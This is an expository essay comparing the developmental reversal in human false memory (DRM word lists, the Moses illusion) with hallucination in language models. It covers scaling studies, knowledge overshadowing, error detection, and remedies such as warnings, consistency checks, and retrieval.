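People falsely remember more critical lures as they grow from childhood to adulthood, even though their memory for the studied words also improves. Psychologists call this a developmental reversal, because most memory errors become rarer over the same years. Larger language models make fewer factual errors overall than smaller ones, but in controlled experiments they more often gave a frequent association in place of a rarer fact.

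### More words remembered, and more lures

Young children usually do worse than adults on memory tests, and other people can mislead them more easily. *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion* (Rosendaul, Su and Ceci, 2023) cites an earlier review in which suggestibility fell with age in 15 of 18 experiments. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that errors on DRM lists instead rise with age. *Are Young Children Susceptible to the False–Memory Illusion?* (Brainerd, Reyna and Forrest, 2002) tested this prediction in three studies with 282 participants. Young children almost never made the error, and even young adolescents made it less often than adults.

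Howe, Wimmer and colleagues (2009), in *An Associative-Activation Theory of Children's and Adults' Memory Illusions*, give figures for four age groups. They read twelve 14-word lists to 250 children and 60 university students, who recalled each list after a 30-second distraction. The last column is calculated from their averages and ignores any other wrong words that people recalled:

| Age | Studied words recalled | Lures recalled | Lures as a share of both |
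|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 14% | 5.3% |
| 7 | 30% | 25% | 5.6% |
| 11 | 43% | 34% | 5.3% |
| 18 | 67% | 41% | 4.2% |

The students recalled almost three times as many lures as the five-year-olds, but nearly four times as many studied words. A word recalled by a student was therefore slightly less likely to be a lure than one recalled by a five-year-old. The reversal concerns how often people make the error, not how reliable their recall is.

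Brainerd, Reyna and Ceci conclude in their review, *Developmental reversals in false memory* (2008), that false memories based on connections of meaning usually increase with age, sometimes enough to make memory less accurate overall. In an experiment that Coburn and colleagues describe, 11-year-olds had more false memories than 6-year-olds both immediately and two or three days later.

### Better gist or faster association?

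Fuzzy-trace theory attributes the reversal to children's difficulty in connecting meanings across a list. A six-year-old may understand "bed", "rest" and "tired" without noticing what they have in common, and so form only a weak gist trace. Howe and colleagues propose instead that children already have many of the associations but activate them slowly and with effort, whereas in adults "bed" activates "sleep" automatically.

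Brainerd and Reyna tested whether shared meaning matters in *Explaining developmental reversals in false memory* (2007). Children aged 6, 10 and 14 studied members of familiar categories. False memory for the same unstudied words rose with age when the studied words were related in meaning, but fell with age when they were not. The increase therefore depends on relations between the words, but this doesn't establish that children need to extract a gist, because unrelated words would also send less combined activation to any one unstudied word.

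Howe and colleagues varied the strength of the associations directly. People falsely recalled 35% of the lures for lists with strong backward associations and 15% for lists with weak ones. The difference appeared at ages 7, 11 and 18, but not at 5. This fits the idea that the youngest children do not yet activate associations automatically, although they recalled so few lures that a difference would have been hard to detect.

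They also gave half the participants a label before each list, such as "fruit" for a list of fruits. If younger children make fewer errors because they miss the gist, a label should increase their errors most. But the effect of labels on false recall did not reliably differ by age. Labels made no real difference for DRM lists (27% with a label and 26% without) but raised false recall for category lists from 26% to 35%. Howe and colleagues attribute this increase to the labels themselves, which were more strongly associated with the lures for category lists than for DRM lists.

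Other results are easier to explain by gist. In a 2006 experiment by Brainerd and colleagues, telling children that the words would have similar meanings increased false memories more at ages 6 and 11 than at 14. Howe and colleagues reply that such a hint could also prompt children to look for associations they would otherwise miss. Most ways of making a theme clearer also strengthen associations, so these experiments can't easily separate the two explanations. Brainerd, Reyna and Ceci claim that improvements in forming "meaning connections" are both necessary and sufficient for the reversal, but this doesn't favor either explanation, because a meaning connection could be a gist or an association.

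Another experiment supports the idea that activation is less automatic in children. Howe (2005) told some children to forget a list they had just heard. Those children later produced fewer of its lures than children who were not told to forget it, whereas adults seem unable to suppress lures in this way.

### When the reversal disappears, and what happens in old age

The age difference disappears when experimenters use pictures instead of words. Howe and colleagues report that pictures reduce false recall without affecting true recall, and they attribute the reduction to weaker activation of associations.

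Knowledge also matters more than age as such. Rosendaul and colleagues describe an experiment in which children heard about a class trip to a zoo. Nine-year-olds who could group animals as predators were more likely than four-year-olds to report predators that the story had not mentioned. But when younger children know more about a subject than older children do, such as the characters in their favorite cartoon, the younger children tend to make more of these errors.

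Young children are usually the most susceptible to false memories suggested by other people. In one experiment, researchers told preschoolers that a man called Sam Stone was clumsy, and later asked leading questions about things he had supposedly damaged. Three- and four-year-olds reported many more false memories than older children. But *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions* cites several exceptions, including a study in which 11- and 12-year-olds adopted other people's mistaken memories more than 6- and 7-year-olds did. *Who Is the Better Eyewitness?* argues that whether false memories increase or decrease with age depends on how quickly and automatically children and adults make associations during an event.

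There is less evidence about old age. Rosendaul and colleagues report that the ability to identify the source of a memory improves until young adulthood and declines from about age 50. Activation-monitoring theory would then predict that older people still activate lures but reject fewer of them. Rosendaul and colleagues cite studies as evidence that false memories of lures increase with age, including one of healthy older adults and people with Alzheimer's disease (Balota and colleagues, 1999). An increase in old age would come from poorer checking, unlike the increase in childhood, which comes from better use of meaning.

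### Three ways to compare small and large models

A claim that larger models hallucinate "more" or "less" can refer to any of these measures:

- **Error rate:** the share of questions that a model answers wrongly.
- **Near-miss share:** the share of its wrong answers that are closely related to the right one.
- **Detectability:** how well a detector can tell its wrong answers from its right ones.

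The share of errors that are near misses can rise even as the number of near misses falls. Suppose a small model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and 10 of those errors are near misses. A larger model gets 16 wrong, including 8 near misses. The near-miss share doubles from 25% to 50%, although the larger model makes fewer near misses and fewer other errors.

### Larger models recall more real references

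In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models, counting some more than once because they were run in different modes. They asked each for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated system searched for every reference and compared its title, authors and other details with real publications. Another language model judged whether the reference was relevant. The researchers multiplied the scores from these two checks to get a quality score from 0 to 1.

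For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted this equation (with the symbols changed here for clarity):

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ N + 0.46 log₁₀ W − 5.19)

N is the number of parameters in billions. W is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training text. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The equation gives these predictions for the most and least common topics:

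| Model size | Climate change (about 1,200,000 works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Model size and topic frequency both improve quality, and together they account for 60% of its variation. Some of the remaining variation comes from differences in training, which can make models of the same size perform quite differently. Smith and colleagues compared existing models, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from size itself.

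Among the recent models, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.847, while Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81. These scores can't be read directly as hallucination rates because a real paper with the wrong year gets partial credit. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores had almost no correlation with topic frequency (0.02), so the gap between its scores on climate change (0.90) and rural school dropout (0.43) may exaggerate its weakness on rare topics.

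The test provides little evidence about abstention because the instructions required ten references and no commentary. Models refused only one of the 912 requests. Şenol and colleagues found that recent models differ greatly in how often they decline or hedge. Declining more often lowers a model's error rate even if it knows no more, so a fair comparison of sizes has to report how often each model declines as well as how often it is wrong.

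### Are more of the remaining errors near misses?

Smith and colleagues also report how many references their system confirmed in full and how many it could not confirm at all. The middle group below is what remains. It contains real papers with some wrong details and cases that the system could not decide:

| Llama model | Fully confirmed | Partly right or unclear | Unconfirmed | Middle group as a share of all but the fully confirmed |
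|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 30% | 28% | 42% | 40% |
| 70 billion | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% |
| 405 billion | 72% | 15% | 13% | 54% |

Larger models make fewer near misses, but near misses seem to make up a larger share of their errors. This share is only a rough measure of associative error, because a wrong publication year may not come from a strong association. Its rise with size fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that associated hallucinations make up more of a model's errors on well-known subjects, where it has learned more.

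The references from the smallest models were often closer to a template. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic.

### When a common association hides a rarer fact

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a more specific kind of error in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answers "Kim Jong Un", who is a politician, because the association with "North Korea" outweighs the word "singer". They found that this error, which they call knowledge overshadowing, can occur even when all the training statements are true.

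They created pairs of statement sets that shared most of their words. In the common set, the shared words and a detail *a* led to answer A. In the rarer set, the same words and a detail *b* led to answer B. An overshadowing error occurs when a model sees detail *b* but still gives answer A. They measured it with a relative rate:

R = (chance of answering A after *b*) / (chance of answering A after *a*)

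The denominator adjusts for how well the model has learned the common statements. Zhang and colleagues trained models on sequences of random tokens, so that they knew exactly how often each statement occurred. R rose in proportion to the logarithm of each of these quantities:

- **Relative popularity:** the number of common statements divided by the number of rarer ones.
- **Relative length:** the length of the shared words and the distinguishing detail together, divided by the length of the detail. In the North Korea example, "singer" is one token out of seven, so the relative length is 7.
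- **Model size:** the number of parameters.

For relative popularity P, the fitted form is

R = a log(P / P₀)

where a and P₀ are constants. The other two quantities have equations of the same form with their own constants. As an illustration with invented constants and base-10 logarithms, let a be 0.3 and P₀ be 0.5. If the common statements outnumber the rarer ones by 5 to 1, R is 0.3 × log₁₀ 10 = 0.30. At 50 to 1, it is 0.60. A model that answers A correctly 90% of the time would then wrongly answer A to 27% of the rarer questions in the first case and 54% in the second. With these constants, R would reach 1 at about 1,100 to 1, so the straight line can't continue indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues tested ratios up to 100 to 1.

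They then trained existing models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on invented facts about places, times and other subjects. The lines fitted to the random-token experiments predicted the new error rates with an average relative error of 8%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models show more overshadowing because they are better at compressing what they learn into general patterns, which can override rare exceptions. This resembles the gist explanation of the developmental reversal, in which a better grasp of the theme produces more errors about particular words. Their mathematical argument shows how greater popularity and length could help a model generalize from the common statements, but it treats model size as fixed, so it supports only part of their explanation.

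The evidence from large commercial models is anecdotal. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of survival, but answered 50% when a longer description of the experiment surrounded the word "dead". Zhang and colleagues could not vary the size or training data of these models.

### Are the remaining errors harder to detect?

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters on a database of facts. Each fact appeared once in every pass through the data, so they knew that a model had seen the right answer. Larger models that trained for longer made fewer errors. The best still made errors on about 5% of the facts they had seen, or about 1.5% when they always chose the most probable token.

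Hron and colleagues then trained detectors to find each model's errors. They measured the detectors' performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. This area was smaller for larger models, so they concluded that larger models' errors are harder to detect.

This conclusion is doubtful, because precision depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Its flags are correct 89% of the time if half the answers are wrong, but only 30% of the time if 5% are wrong, although it distinguishes wrong answers from right ones equally well in both cases. Hron and colleagues state that their measure does not depend on the error rate, but even random guessing scores about 0.5 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.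 AUROC would not have this problem. Even so, someone checking the flagged answers will find more false alarms per real error in a larger model.

### Which measure shows a reversal?

In the human reversal, older children remember more of the studied words than younger children do, but also falsely remember more lures from the same lists. Larger models make fewer errors overall, and they also tend to reject lures better when the word list is in the prompt. Even if near misses make up a larger share of their errors, this is not a reversal if the number of near misses falls. The children's results have no direct counterpart to detectability, which is how easily someone can find the errors.

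Overshadowing is the best candidate for a model error that grows with size. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model gave one particular tempting answer, much as a DRM test measures how often people recall one lure. The rate rose with model size when the popularity ratio stayed the same. This seems to conflict with Hron and colleagues' finding that larger models make fewer errors on facts they have seen. The results probably differ because Hron and colleagues showed their models every fact equally often, whereas Zhang and colleagues made some statements more common than others.

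Nobody has shown that this reversal continues in models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Smith and colleagues found that larger models did better on rare topics too, but they asked for references, a task with no single tempting wrong answer. A more direct test would ask models of different sizes, trained on the same text, both ordinary questions and questions with a known lure. If there were a reversal, the larger models would answer more of the ordinary questions correctly but choose the lures more often.

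Even then, size would be an imperfect counterpart to age. An 11-year-old has both a more mature brain and six more years of experience than a 5-year-old, so researchers would also need to compare models of the same size at different stages of training.

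## What reduces false recall, and does it work on models?

Warnings, studying items in a distinctive way, and deliberate checking reduce people's false memories of critical lures but rarely eliminate them. Each strategy has a rough counterpart for language models, which works best when the model has learned almost nothing about the subject or has learned a fact that rules out the wrong answer. The most effective remedy is to give the model a text to consult, which is more like looking something up than remembering it carefully.

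*Two types of recollection based monitoring in younger and older adults* credits Gallo (2004) with distinguishing two ways that people check their own memories. In diagnostic monitoring, people reject a word because they don't have the memory they would expect to have if they had seen it. In disqualifying monitoring, they reject it because they remember something that rules it out.

### Warning people about the missing word

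Experimenters can explain how the lists work and ask people not to accept the missing word. Gallo, Roberts and Seamon (1997) found that this reduced false recognition without eliminating it. McDermott and Roediger (1998), in *Attempting to Avoid Illusory Memories*, found that the error persisted even with an explicit warning and an immediate test.

The timing of the warning matters. In a 2002 experiment, 72 students heard eight lists of ten words. A third of them got no warning, a third got one before the lists, and a third got one between the lists and the test. The last column is calculated from the group averages and gives the d′ for telling studied words from lures:

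| Warning | Studied words accepted | Lures accepted | Lures accepted, list never heard | d′, studied words and lures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 78% | 31% | 0.3 |
| Before the lists | 78% | 43% | 23% | 1.0 |
| After the lists | 79% | 59% | 21% | 0.6 |

Both warnings made students more cautious in general, since they also accepted fewer lures from lists they had never heard. With that baseline subtracted, false recognition fell from 47 percentage points to 20 after the early warning and to 38 after the late one, though the second drop was not reliable. In a second experiment, a late warning reliably helped young adults when the words came slowly.

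An early warning lets people look for the missing word while they listen. Of the 24 students who got one, 23 said they had tried to identify the word, as the experimenters had suggested. Someone who thinks "this list is about sleep, but nobody has said 'sleep'" can later remember noticing that the word was missing. Cadavid, Beato and colleagues (2021), in *Feelings of Contrast at Test Reduce False Memory in the Deese/Roediger-McDermott Paradigm*, call this strategy "identify-to-reject". After a late warning, a person can still work out that "sleep" was the theme, but not from that alone whether the word was on the list.

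In *Associative false recognition occurs without strategic criterion shifts* (Gallo, Roediger and McDermott, 2001), a late warning reduced false recognition when none of the lists included their theme word, so that people could safely reject every theme word. When half the lists included their theme word, the late warning had little effect. Gallo and colleagues conclude that people don't accept theme words they never studied just because they are willing to guess, since the warned participants were trying to avoid the error. Miller, Guerin and Wolford (2011) dispute this conclusion in *The Strategic Nature of False Recognition in the DRM Paradigm*.

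Even an early warning fails if people can't identify the lure in time. Heit, Brockdorff and Lamberts (2004), in *Strategic processes in false recognition memory*, mixed the words from eight lists and gave people about a second and a half to answer. The warning made people less willing to call anything old, but no better at telling lures from studied words. In *The corrective effects of warning on false memories in the DRM paradigm*, distraction during study increased false recall of lures, and a warning did not prevent the increase.

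Practice can make a warning much more effective. In *Attempting to avoid false memories in the Deese/Roediger-McDermott paradigm*, Watson, McDermott and Balota (2004) had people study and recall the same 60 words five times. Young adults who had been warned almost stopped recalling the lures by the second attempt. General training in attending to the source of a memory seems less promising, since Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025) report in *Trained but still tricked* that it did not reduce false memories.

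### Warning a model

The closest counterpart for models is a prompt that warns of misleading questions or allows the model to say "I don't know". For questions that a model answers from its weights, any such prompt is a late warning. It can change how the model answers, but not the associations the model already learned during training.

When the list is in the prompt, however, a warning placed before it can affect how the model processes the words, because in most language models each token's hidden states depend only on earlier text. Models already reject nearly all lures when they can read the list, which leaves little for a warning to improve. A better test would compare warnings placed before and after the list in the hybrid models that accepted most lures when they had only their recurrent state.

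Permission to express doubt exposes many errors, as it did in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but models may also decline questions they would have answered correctly. Suppose that a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and that its mistakes consist of 20 unassociated errors and 10 associated ones. If an instruction had the same effect as Cheang and colleagues' refusal tuning, the results would be:

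| | Before | Declined | Still answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 20.7 | 49.3 |
| Unassociated errors | 20 | 16.4 | 3.6 |
| Associated errors | 10 | 2.8 | 7.2 |

The model's accuracy on the questions it still answered would rise from 70% to 82%, but it would lose about 21 right answers while avoiding 19 wrong ones. Associated errors would rise from one-third to two-thirds of its mistakes. For these errors, the instruction would work like the warning in Heit and colleagues' experiment, making the model more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

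Kalai and colleagues suggest a prompt that tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 points at a threshold of 75% and 9 at 90%. A model whose chance of being right is p therefore gains on average from answering only if p is greater than t. This makes the trade-off explicit, but it depends on the model's confidence being accurate. A model that is 95% confident in "Chicago" should give that answer under either threshold, even if it is wrong.

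The wording of a question can also act as a warning. Jung and Gonen found that some models rejected invented terms far more often when asked whether they existed than when asked what they meant. Asking first whether a term exists could therefore catch many invented terms, but not false statements about real things. General requests for accuracy are less reliable, since a request for truthful responses led Llama-3.1-8B to change its correct answer about Greenland's national animal.

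### Expecting a vivid memory

People also make fewer errors when the studied items are easy to remember in detail. Israel and Schacter (1997), in *Pictorial encoding reduces false recognition of semantic associates*, played recorded word lists to students. Some students saw a line drawing with each spoken word, while others saw the printed word. These are the results of the second experiment, which had 36 students:

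| Test item | Accepted after printed words | Accepted after drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Studied | 79% | 78% |
| Critical lure | 66% | 35% |
| List word, list never studied | 21% | 9% |
| Lure, list never studied | 28% | 8% |

In *Suppressing False Recognition in Younger and Older Adults*, Schacter, Israel and Racine (1999) found that showing people a drawing of each studied item cut false recognition almost in half without reducing correct recognition. In the first experiment, acceptance of lures fell from 47% to 17%. They call the likely strategy the distinctiveness heuristic, a form of diagnostic monitoring. A person who has seen a drawing of every studied item expects to remember one for the lure "sleep" too, and rejects the word when no drawing comes to mind. Drawings also substantially reduced false recognition in older adults.

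The heuristic makes people stricter about every new item, related to a list or not. The averages in the table give a d′ of about 1.0 between lures from studied lists and lures from unstudied ones in both groups, so lures from studied lists stood out from other new items as much with drawings as without them. The drawings probably also strengthened memory for the studied items, which would explain why correct recognition did not fall. After Israel and Schacter subtracted the baseline for unstudied lists, false recognition fell from 38 to 27 percentage points, but the difference was not reliable.

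Distinctive study may also work by preventing the error from forming. If people concentrate on what is special about each word, they may pay less attention to what the words have in common, so they activate the lure less or form a weaker gist. Huff, Bodner and Gretz (2020), in *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm*, had people solve an anagram to produce each studied word. Their signal detection analysis suggests that solving anagrams both reduced the misleading information people stored and made them check their memories more strictly. The task reduced errors equally for critical lures and other related words.

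In *Examining the effects of pleasantness ratings on correct and false recognition*, Alvarez-Martinez, Sampedro-Vizcaya and Fernandez-Rey (2024) asked people to rate how pleasant each word was. The ratings improved correct recognition, but false recognition fell only when people also had to think of a single reason for each rating.

It is also unclear how general the effect of pictures is. Smith and Hunt (2019), in *When do pictures reduce false memory?*, point out that people do not consistently name Israel and Schacter's drawings as the experimenters intended. *False Recognition*, a retest that paired the pictures with written words instead of spoken ones, found no evidence that the pictures reduced the error.

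### Asking a model for details

A similar check for a model is to ask for details it should be able to give if its answer is real. For example, if a model cites a paper, a user can ask who wrote it several times, in separate conversations. In 2023, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues tested this idea on references generated by models. The models often gave inconsistent author lists for invented papers and accurate ones for real papers. The check uses no information from outside the model. The conversations have to be separate because a model could otherwise repeat the names it had already given.

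This check is fairly similar to diagnostic monitoring, because both a person and a tester reject an item when the expected details are missing. But people in the picture experiments had seen a drawing of every studied item, so they had good reason to expect one. A model may have seen the title of an obscure paper without learning its authors, and the check would then reject a real paper.

Inconsistent details can also mean that only part of a reference is wrong, as when Llama 3.2 1B gave several publication years for one real book. A tester who compared each detail separately would doubt the dates but not the book.

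The check is less suited to associative errors, where the wrong answer is often a real thing with well-known details. When Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper that someone else wrote, it might well have listed the same authors every time. A tester who looked only for consistency would accept the answer. The tester would catch the error only by noticing that Karpathy was not on the list, which requires disqualifying monitoring.

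Cheang and colleagues also found that agreement among repeated answers was much less useful for detecting associated errors than unassociated ones. Asking about details might work better than repeating the original question, but a test of this would have to report the two kinds of error separately.

### Using other memories to rule a word out

The simplest kind of disqualifying monitoring is to recall the whole list. Psychologists call this strategy recall-to-reject, and it is closely related to recollection rejection in fuzzy-trace theory. Someone who knows that a list had three words and remembers all of them can conclude that "sleep" wasn't a fourth. Cadavid and colleagues cite Gallo's 2004 finding that false recognition was extremely low for such short lists.

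Recall-to-reject rarely works for an ordinary DRM list, because people seldom recall every word, and any word they forgot could have been "sleep". If people recall each word independently, with a 90% chance for each, they would recall a full three-word list 73% of the time. With a 62% chance for each word, about the rate in the 1995 experiments, they would recall a full 15-word list less than once in a thousand attempts. *Associative Recognition in Alzheimer's Disease* also argues that recall-to-reject may be of little use in the basic task, even for young adults.

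Repetition makes the strategy more useful. The same paper describes an experiment by Budson and colleagues (2000) in which people studied the same lists and took a recognition test five times. False recognition fell in healthy people, who probably learned the lists well enough to notice that the lures were missing. It rose in people with Alzheimer's disease, probably because repetition strengthened their memory of the theme without giving them the memories they needed to reject the lure.

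People may also reject a word without recalling the full list, because remembering "mug" can make them realize why "cup" seems familiar. Cadavid and colleagues tested this with 140 students, using lists with three lures each. Students who saw all three lures on the test accepted a smaller share of them than students who saw only one. Cadavid and colleagues suggest that seeing more related words helped students notice the contrast between words they had studied and words that only seemed familiar.

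### Recalling the competing answer

A model can use a similar strategy when a question has only one right answer. A person has one birthplace, so recalling "Honolulu" rules out "Chicago". It doesn't work for facts that can be true of several people. Recalling that Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. does not rule out Eric Clapton, so a model also has to use the fact that only Clapton was associated with the All-Stars.

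Hu and colleagues' 2026 questions about similar scientists give the best evidence that models can do this. They tested whether a model knew the decisive fact about each scientist, so we can divide its wrong choices into those it made despite knowing both facts and the rest. These figures, calculated from their results, are errors per 100 questions:

| Model | Both facts known, less reasoning | Both facts known, more reasoning | Other errors, less reasoning | Other errors, more reasoning |
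|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.5 | 2.3 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20.5 | 4.8 | 16.7 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

More reasoning removed over three-quarters of the errors that Claude and DeepSeek made when they had answered separate questions about both facts correctly, and a smaller share of their other errors. We would expect this difference if reasoning let the models recall the two facts and compare them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other errors also fell and both models answered more of the separate factual questions correctly when they reasoned more. GPT-5.2 and Gemini made fewer errors to begin with and improved little or not at all.

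This closely resembles recall-to-reject in one respect, since both a person and a model need information incompatible with the tempting answer. But a person who recalls a full list also relies on knowing that it is complete. A model's recall of a scientist's career may be incomplete, so if its answer doesn't mention an award, that is weak evidence that the scientist never won it.

Tan and colleagues found that asking a model whether its own answer is true works less well for errors it repeats every time than for errors that vary. The association that produced the answer "Chicago" may also lead the model to judge "Obama was born in Chicago" as true. It might work better to ask for the state or hospital where Obama was born, without mentioning Chicago, and then compare the answers.

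### Giving the model a source

All the checks so far use only what the model has already learned, unless the prompt's writer supplies the competing answer. Search and retrieval bring in outside information. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the models made few or no errors.

When Llama-3.1-8B knew the relevant facts, Tong and colleagues' keyword-removal method, an internal check, detected its errors almost as well as checking its answers against both profiles did. Across all questions, including those whose facts the model didn't know, checking against the profiles worked much better. This suggests that outside information helps most when the model lacks the relevant facts, because an internal check can't supply them.

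People can also look things up outside the laboratory. Someone who is unsure whether "sleep" was on a list can ask to see the list, but this replaces their memory instead of improving it. Retrieval therefore has no real counterpart among the three human strategies, although comparing an answer with the retrieved text can resemble recall-to-reject.

The benefit also depends on finding the right text. In Sánchez's tests, models answered fewer questions correctly when a folder contained irrelevant documents as well as relevant ones. A search for "Obama" and "Chicago" has a similar weakness, because many accurate pages mention both. The co-occurrence that misled the model would then seem to confirm its answer. A search for Obama's birthplace without the suspected answer is a fairer test.

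A source can also be wrong, and the older models in *ClashEval* often replaced a correct answer with a false one from a document. If a developer tells a model to rely on whatever it retrieves, the model may replace correct answers as well as wrong ones. Comparing several sources would help, unless they all copied the same mistake.

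## Where does the comparison break down?

The comparison is weakest when it treats a model's false statement about the world as a false memory of an event. A model that answers from its weights has no study list to recall, and many of its errors concern facts it never learned, with no misleading association. A closer human counterpart is a mistake in general knowledge, which people often make even when they know the right answer. The comparison also breaks down because developers train models in ways that change how readily they answer and how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

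### What "the same mechanism" could mean

People and models could share a pattern of errors, a computation or a physical process. Each claim needs different evidence:

| What might match | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Pattern of errors | People and models fail on the same items, and the same changes (stronger associations, warnings, delays) raise or lower the errors of both |
| Computation | Interfering with corresponding steps has corresponding effects, and other computations that could produce the same errors fail to explain these effects |
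| Physical process | The same kind of physical parts carry out the steps |

When a person and a language model make the same mistake, that doesn't establish that the same computation produced it. This problem also arises in explaining human errors alone. Activation-monitoring theory and MINERVA 2 both predict that people will accept "sleep", but the first explains this by activation spreading along links between words, and the second by adding up similarities. A researcher who saw only the errors could not tell which explanation was correct.

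The physical processes differ, since brains are made of living cells and models run on computer chips. This doesn't settle the other two questions, because different physical processes can carry out the same procedure. For example, people can add by carrying digits with either an abacus or pencil and paper.

### Errors about events and errors about facts

A false memory of "sleep" concerns one occasion, while "Obama was born in Chicago" is a mistake about the world. But people make associative errors about facts too. In a US study by Tauber and colleagues (2013), 30% of people named Baghdad as the capital of Afghanistan and 21% named Budapest as the capital of India, according to Discover Magazine's *How USA General Knowledge Has Changed, 1980 - 2012*. The United States had recently fought wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so many people would have heard Baghdad and Afghanistan mentioned together.

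People usually make factual mistakes without high confidence. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* compared general-knowledge questions with short problems designed to suggest a wrong answer. On the general-knowledge questions, people were 0.83 standard deviations more confident when they were right, and their average confidence in wrong answers was below the middle of the scale. On the misleading problems, they were as confident in their wrong answers as they were in correct answers to the general-knowledge questions. The tests also differ in other ways, such as the reasoning the misleading problems require, but the result suggests that confidence in an error depends more on whether the wrong answer is tempting than on whether the error concerns an event or a fact.

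### Knowing about Noah and answering "two"

The Moses illusion shows that people can know a fact and still fail to use it. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) gave 200 people 40 trivia questions online. Half of the questions contained a wrong name or term, such as "Moses" in the question about the ark. The options for that question included "two", "This question can't be answered in this form", "Don't know" and a wrong number. The instructions warned that some questions couldn't be answered.

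People answered 53% of the distorted questions as if the name in them were correct, and called only 32% unanswerable. The experimenters later asked for each correct name directly, for example which biblical figure took the animals on the ark, and people knew it 73% of the time. In those cases the error rate was still 52%, so ignorance explains very little of the illusion.

Lack of effort doesn't explain much of it either. In another experiment, 315 students answered similar questions. Some gained money for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one. Students accepted 48% of the distorted questions with no money at stake, 45% with 15 cents and 40% with 30 cents. The number of correct answers did not reliably rise.

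As with word lists, the error depends on a close relation between the wrong item and the right one. Replacing "Moses" with "Nixon" eliminates the error. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) lists a Dutch experiment in which people missed 29% of closely related substitutions and 16% of less related ones. In another listed experiment, memorizing the relevant facts just before the test hardly helped. People missed 34% of the substitutions with this preparation and 40% without it.

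A common explanation is partial matching, in which people compare only some parts of a question with what they know. A biblical figure, animals and an ark are usually enough for a match. People seem to miss the error rather than notice it and politely ignore it. In experiments, people answered faster and more accurately when told to overlook small errors than when they had to catch them. If they normally noticed the errors, overlooking them should have been an extra step that slowed them down.

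Psychologists use the term "knowledge neglect" when people fail to use what they know to spot incorrect information. Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020) describes a study in which students at Duke University missed the error in 41% of distorted questions, although they could later give the correct fact.

Such errors can also affect what people say later. Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, asked people general-knowledge questions, then two weeks later had them read stories with errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb". On a later test, people repeated some of the errors, even for questions they had first answered correctly with the highest confidence. The stories misled them as much about facts they had known as about facts they had not known. The older models in *ClashEval*, by contrast, were less likely to adopt a document's false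 answer when they had given their own answer a high probability.

Language models have shown the Moses illusion too. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), a version of GPT-3 accepted the false premise in 72% of such questions. The researchers checked its knowledge in a separate conversation, much as psychologists do with people. For example, after the model named the architect of the Sagrada Familia in response to a question that placed the church in the wrong city, they asked it where the church is. Most smaller models did not show the illusion, because they could not understand the question or lacked the knowledge. Newer models still make related errors. The models Hu and colleagues tested had the decisive fact about each of two scientists but chose the wrong scientist.

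### Errors that need no association

Kalai and colleagues' explanation of many model errors does not require a tempting wrong answer. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern that would let a model work out one it has not seen.

Suppose a model reads many statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of these statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. This share is called the singleton rate. It also estimates how often a new statement from the same source would be about someone whose birthday the model has never seen, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Here, that would probably be about one new statement in five. The model can only guess those birthdays, and nearly all of its guesses will be wrong. It may still remember perfectly well the birthdays it saw once.

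The theorem for such arbitrary facts says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training statements, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from calibration. The following cases assume that δ is 0:

| Training statements (N) | Singleton rate (s) | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
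|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 20% | 18.0% |

With more data, the lower bound approaches the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this bound.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match its training text badly, because people who write about birthdays mostly state them. Its δ would be large, and pretraining pushes δ toward 0. The theorem therefore applies to models that imitate text well, and Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. A system that looked up answers in a fixed database, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

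### Why models keep guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Tests that score "I don't know" as a wrong answer work against this goal, because they reward guessing.

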